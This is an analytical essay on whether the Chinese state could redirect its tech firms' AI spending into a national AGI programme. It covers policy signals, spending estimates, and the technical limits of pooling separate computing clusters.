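Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 had a different emphasis. Xinhua's commentary on it lists open-source development, safety, AI for every industry, and help for poorer countries, and quotes Xi as saying that AI should not be one country's solo. A leader is unlikely to announce a national race at an international conference, so the speech is weak evidence of China's plans at home.

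The tone changed somewhat in November, when the party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China researcher Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, though it may be only the journal's view and the article did not call for slowing down. On 27 November a commentary on Qiushi's website repeated that AI must stay under human control. Xi and President Trump had already agreed in September to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and after they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". People who talk this way evidently think very powerful AI is possible, which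 they would have to believe before starting an AGI programme, but none of them told companies to build it.

Officials want to pool computing power, but for general use. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) describes the national computing network as a future utility, decades in the making, that customers could use like electricity. In late November, three agencies published a plan for faster links within and between computing centres, according to ChinaTechNews' *How China Is Building an 'Intelligent Internet,' Writing Global AI Rules* (2026). Faster links could one day help a joint training project, but the planned utility would serve everyone rather than reserve computing power for one laboratory.

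The plan's promotion of public clouds should even send more state computing to private providers such as Alibaba. Schaefer writes in DigiChina that China's cloud utilisation rate is about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States, because state-owned companies and government agencies tend to keep machines on their own premises.

### The American call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. It defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. Under the proposal, Congress would authorise and fund multi-year government contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI equipment the highest priority rating, which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue.

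The proposal assumed that China was in the same race. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". The commission did not identify a Chinese programme with that goal, and two years later none has come to light. Chinese companies were trying to catch up with American models, but that doesn't imply a state project.

The commission's design is still useful for thinking about China because it leaves companies in control of their budgets. The government would pay them for the work and give them priority access to scarce parts. Beijing could do both without the mobilisation law.

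### The party could command the firms, and would if AGI mattered enough

Johnson makes the fullest case that the party already wants AGI. In Johnson's account, the leadership pursues both advanced research and wide use of AI, because use brings income and political support while breakthroughs bring independence from the United States. A central programme could build on several existing efforts. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. City measures in 2023 called for pooling computing power from several clouds, partly for AGI research. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened an AGI software centre in 2024, and Shanghai published its own AGI programme the next year.

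Cheng Shi, the chief economist of ICBC International, sees the state's ability to coordinate capital, computing networks and industries as China's main advantage in AI, according to China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race*. Cheng argues that policy banks and government funds can supply "patient capital" that markets would not. But Cheng is describing money that the state lends or invests, and says little about money that Tencent earns.

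The firms' history supports the view better than Cheng's essay does. After the campaign of 2020 to 2023, managers would hesitate to refuse a direct request from Xi, and some of their researchers already need permission to travel. Policy can also change fast. AI agents appeared in the five-year plan only a few months after they became popular. Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst whom Qian quotes, was relieved that Beijing did not seem convinced about AGI, but worried about what it might do if it became convinced late, since the cost of catching up rises with delay.

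The evidence that the leadership intends a national AGI effort is weak. Johnson treats Eddie Wu's statement that AGI is a certainty as a sign of what the party-state believes, although Wu was addressing Alibaba's customers. The local AGI programmes look partly like ordinary competition for investment. Anhui province, for example, offered subsidies to winners of its AGI contest if they set up there. Still, the leadership has enough control that it could launch a programme quickly if it changed its mind, and outsiders might not know until the work had begun.

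### The party prefers wide use and competition

Many influential figures in Chinese AI doubt that AGI should come first. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thinks bringing AI to everyone matters more, and Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, wants to concentrate on practical problems. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes an industry that competes on efficiency, adoption and robots, in which Wu and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng are unusual for their interest in AGI. Chip shortages and official policy both push companies toward those priorities.

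On this view, officials use incentives to get what they want from the firms. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% advantage for domestic products when public bodies compare bids. Charles Sun of Yale argues in DigiChina that such measures make it cheapest for companies to follow state priorities, so officials don't need to tell them which models to build.

In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 records from China's register of AI services, up to November 2025, and called the result "a free-for-all, not a central plan". Since 2023 developers have had to file a generative model with regulators before offering it to the public, and private companies have dominated the filings every year. Among the telecoms operators, China Telecom had filed five models of its own and China Mobile three. Many state bodies built narrow tools, such as a model for civil engineers. Most leading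 developers had spread their filings over video, shopping, games and office software, and few had concentrated on large text models as a path to AGI.

Local governments shaped the pattern more visibly than Beijing did. Five provinces accounted for over 80% of development and deployment. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its top reward for a filed model from 2 million to 5 million yuan ($0.7 million), and Hangzhou offered 50 million yuan ($7.5 million) for certain foundation models. Qian warns that some models may have been filed mainly to collect these rewards.

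The register is good evidence about the public market but weak evidence about whether a national AGI effort exists. As Qian acknowledges, it excludes military work and models that companies use only internally, and it doesn't show most updates, so DeepSeek's successive models share one entry. It also gives a hospital chatbot the same weight as Alibaba's Qwen. The register would look the same if four companies were secretly preparing a joint training run. Uncoordinated competition among companies also doesn't prove that the party would be unable to end it.

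In a later, less reassuring essay, Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" but finds that scientists who believe in AGI are gaining influence, often by presenting their research as part of AI Plus. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute built a system that discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and described it in the language of official adoption targets. The start-up MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Counting mentions of AGI in policy documents would miss both developments.

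Many of these scientists expect AGI to come from robots that learn by acting in the physical world. If the party adopted that theory, its programme might need factories, robots and sensor data more than one enormous computing cluster. Pooling the internet firms' servers would then be only part of the task, and might not come first.

### Command would gain little while chips are scarce

Several of these analysts make points that support the argument that the party could take control of the spending but would get little for it, though none makes that argument explicitly. Schaefer writes that the state can do only so much to speed up chip development. Rhodium Group stresses how much the firms' AI spending depends on their older consumer businesses.

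A government order cannot produce more accelerators next year, so a national project would have to take them from the firms' customers or from their research teams. If it took them from customers, the firms would have less income to spend on the next generation of chips. Taking them from research teams would replace several experienced laboratories with one new organisation.

China's shortage of computing power is large enough to make this argument persuasive. By Epoch AI's estimates, matching just one American site, Colossus 2, would have taken more than half of the AI computing power China had at the end of 2025.

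But a programme could be worthwhile without increasing the country's total computing power. State command would require large sacrifices, but if the leadership believed that one very large model would be decisive, it might accept worse chatbots and slower cloud growth for a year to get it.

### An estimate of the redirectable spending

A simple formula gives an idea of the sums:

redirectable spending = total × share not yet committed × share usable for training × efficiency kept after pooling

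The total is Rhodium's $139 billion for 2026, which also covers Huawei and the state-owned telecoms operators. The shares in the first two rows below are illustrative, because no company publishes them.

| Case | Total ($bn) | Not committed | Usable for training | Efficiency kept | Result ($bn a year) | Relative to Meta's $140bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, illustrative | 139 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 22 | 16% |
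| Generous, illustrative | 139 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 60 | 43% |
| Training share from a forecast for 2029 | 139 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 11 | 8% |
| Same, with ByteDance's smaller budget | 99 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 8 | 6% |

Tencent's accounts give some indication of the uncommitted share. Its long-term prepayments, deposits and similar assets stood at 91 billion yuan ($14 billion) in June 2026, or 35% of the roughly 260 billion yuan of cash capex that its guidance implies for 2027. If all of the 86 billion yuan that it prepaid in the next quarter went into similar contracts, that would rise to 68%. Between a third and two thirds of the capex would therefore be uncommitted. The comparison is rough because some of the prepaid money may be for rent, which capex excludes, but it suggests that an uncommitted share of 0.5 is more realistic than 0.8, at least for Tencent.

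The only sourced figure for training's share of computing is a forecast. Stan (2026), in *China's AI industry is moving from models to agents*, cites a China Telecom report projecting that inference will make up 80% of the country's computing market by 2029, which would leave about 20% for training. That reflects how owners are expected to use their machines, and the state could insist on more training. Raising the share to 60% would mean taking a large part of the capacity that now serves users of Doubao or WorkBuddy, assuming those chips can train models at all.

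The efficiency values are guesses, because no one seems to have published measurements of a training run that pools several Chinese firms' machines. Values of 0.8 or 0.9 may be reasonable if every job stays inside one cluster, but both are probably too high for a single run across different firms' chips.

Even the generous result is less than half of what Meta, the smallest spender of the four US giants, expects to invest in 2026, and 27% of Amazon's $220 billion. These comparisons are somewhat unfair to China, since Meta doesn't spend its whole budget on training either. If Meta also spent 40% on training, that would be $56 billion, and the cautious Chinese result would be two fifths of that.

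ByteDance is perhaps a more useful comparison. The same 40% of the $70 billion budget it was discussing in May would be $28 billion for training, more than the $22 billion from pooling every company's uncommitted money in the cautious case. If ByteDance does spend $70 billion, the state could get a programme of about this size by persuading that one company.

The state could afford an AGI programme of this size. The cautious estimate is about 149 billion yuan a year, which is two and a half times the entire national AI fund but less than half of the third phase of the chip fund. If the leadership wanted such a programme, it could buy the computing power instead of confiscating it, though enough chips would be harder to find than the money.

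### Why several clusters do not make one

To train a large model, engineers divide each batch of data among thousands of chips. Each chip calculates how the model's parameters should change, and the chips combine their results before starting the next step. Fast links make this exchange quick inside one data centre, but between cities it can take longer than the calculation itself.

Suppose two firms train a one-trillion-parameter model together at separate sites and store each correction in two bytes. Each site must then send two terabytes at every step, which takes 40 seconds over a dedicated line of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second. With the ten trillion parameters that ByteDance's next model may have, it would take nearly seven minutes. A training step usually lasts seconds or tens of seconds, so the chips would be idle most of the time. A hundred such lines would cut the seven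 minutes to four seconds. Money can therefore reduce the obstacle of distance, which is one reason the November plan for faster links between computing centres matters.

Clusters can also exchange results less often. In the 2023 paper *DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind researchers had eight groups of machines train separately for hundreds of steps at a time. The groups communicated 500 times less than if they had exchanged results at every step, and the resulting model was about as good. The models had at most 400 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A year later, the start-up Prime Intellect used the method to train a model of 10 billion parameters on machines across three continents. Firms that pooled their clusters would have to make the method work for models hundreds of times larger, and a failed attempt could waste months of computing.

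The mixture of chips is harder to deal with. Each of the four firms has its own combination of domestic and Nvidia accelerators. If one firm contributes 10,000 chips and another contributes 10,000 that are half as fast, dividing the work equally makes the fast chips wait for the slow ones at every step, and all 20,000 do no more than the fast ones could alone. Dividing the work in proportion to speed could in principle raise the output to that of 15,000 fast chips. But engineers would have to write and test the training code for each type of chip, and small differences in how the chips round numbers can make errors difficult to trace.

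Hardware failures would interrupt training more often too, because a run that depends on every machine stops whenever one fails, and doubling the number of machines roughly doubles the interruptions. The companies would also have to share training code, data and methods, which are among their most valuable secrets. ByteDance and Alibaba have little reason to do that willingly while they compete for the same customers.

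The state could avoid most of these problems by leaving the old clusters alone and sending a year's new chips of one type to a single site, staffed by engineers from several firms. The "ultra-large-scale" clusters in the five-year plan, so far only the subject of feasibility studies, might be used this way. Chip supply would still limit the effort, and Tencent and ByteDance could not buy the chips sent to the national site.

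### Shared chips, merged labs and reserved capacity

Milder arrangements than pooling would probably give the state more benefit for the effort. The simplest is to give a favoured laboratory priority for scarce chips. Officials already approve H200 imports one purchase at a time, and they may have influence over whose designs SMIC makes first. They could favour one AGI project without changing any company's budget, although lower-priority firms would have money they couldn't spend well.

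DeepSeek is the closest thing to an existing pool of state and private money. The Decoder reports that most investors in its 2026 funding round had to join a partnership that Liang manages, which gave them no voting rights and locked up their money for five years. Only the national AI fund invested directly and kept its votes. Tencent and the battery maker CATL were among the largest outside backers, and Liang himself put in about 20 billion yuan ($3.0 billion). He had told investors that AGI research came before short-term profit. Fortune (2026) reports that by July DeepSeek was seeking more money, partly for computing capacity.

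Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes DeepSeek as a national champion whose valuation rests partly on the expectation of state support. This makes it the obvious company to lead a national AGI effort if Beijing wants one. But investors chose to join, Liang still runs the company, and nobody has reported that Tencent must give it chips. The AGI he is aiming for may also be more modest than Americans would assume, since Asia Society found that Chinese laboratories generally use the term to mean a system "smart enough to do human work".

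Merging laboratories would go further. Chinese developers now repeat much of each other's work, since each has to collect data, test designs and pay for its own large training runs. If four laboratories each had enough chips for one big run, a merged laboratory could attempt a run four times as large, as long as the chips were compatible and in one place. But the country would lose independent attempts. Seed's leaders, for example, disagree with several competitors about something as basic as distillation, and with only one laboratory, the country would depend on that laboratory being right about such questions.

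Reserving capacity looks like the most practical option. The government could rent, say, a tenth of each firm's machines for a chosen laboratory and pay the normal price. The five-year plan already encourages the public purchase and leasing of computing power. The private economy law forbids officials to demand contributions, but it does not prevent them from buying a service. Each job would stay within one firm's cluster, so nobody would have to connect T-Head's chips to Huawei's.

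A tenth of four separate companies' machines would not train the largest model, but it could do much of the supporting work. For instance, the mass production of training text that Zhu Wenjia of ByteDance described can easily be split among distant sites and different chips, because each machine can write and check its texts without waiting for the others. Many tests of new designs can be split the same way, as can much of the practice by which models improve at coding. As more of the work of building a model takes this form, scattered capacity becomes more useful, and the training share in the estimate becomes too pessimistic. The main training run would still need one large, uniform cluster. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are the firms most likely to own such a cluster in 2027, and each wants it for its own next model.
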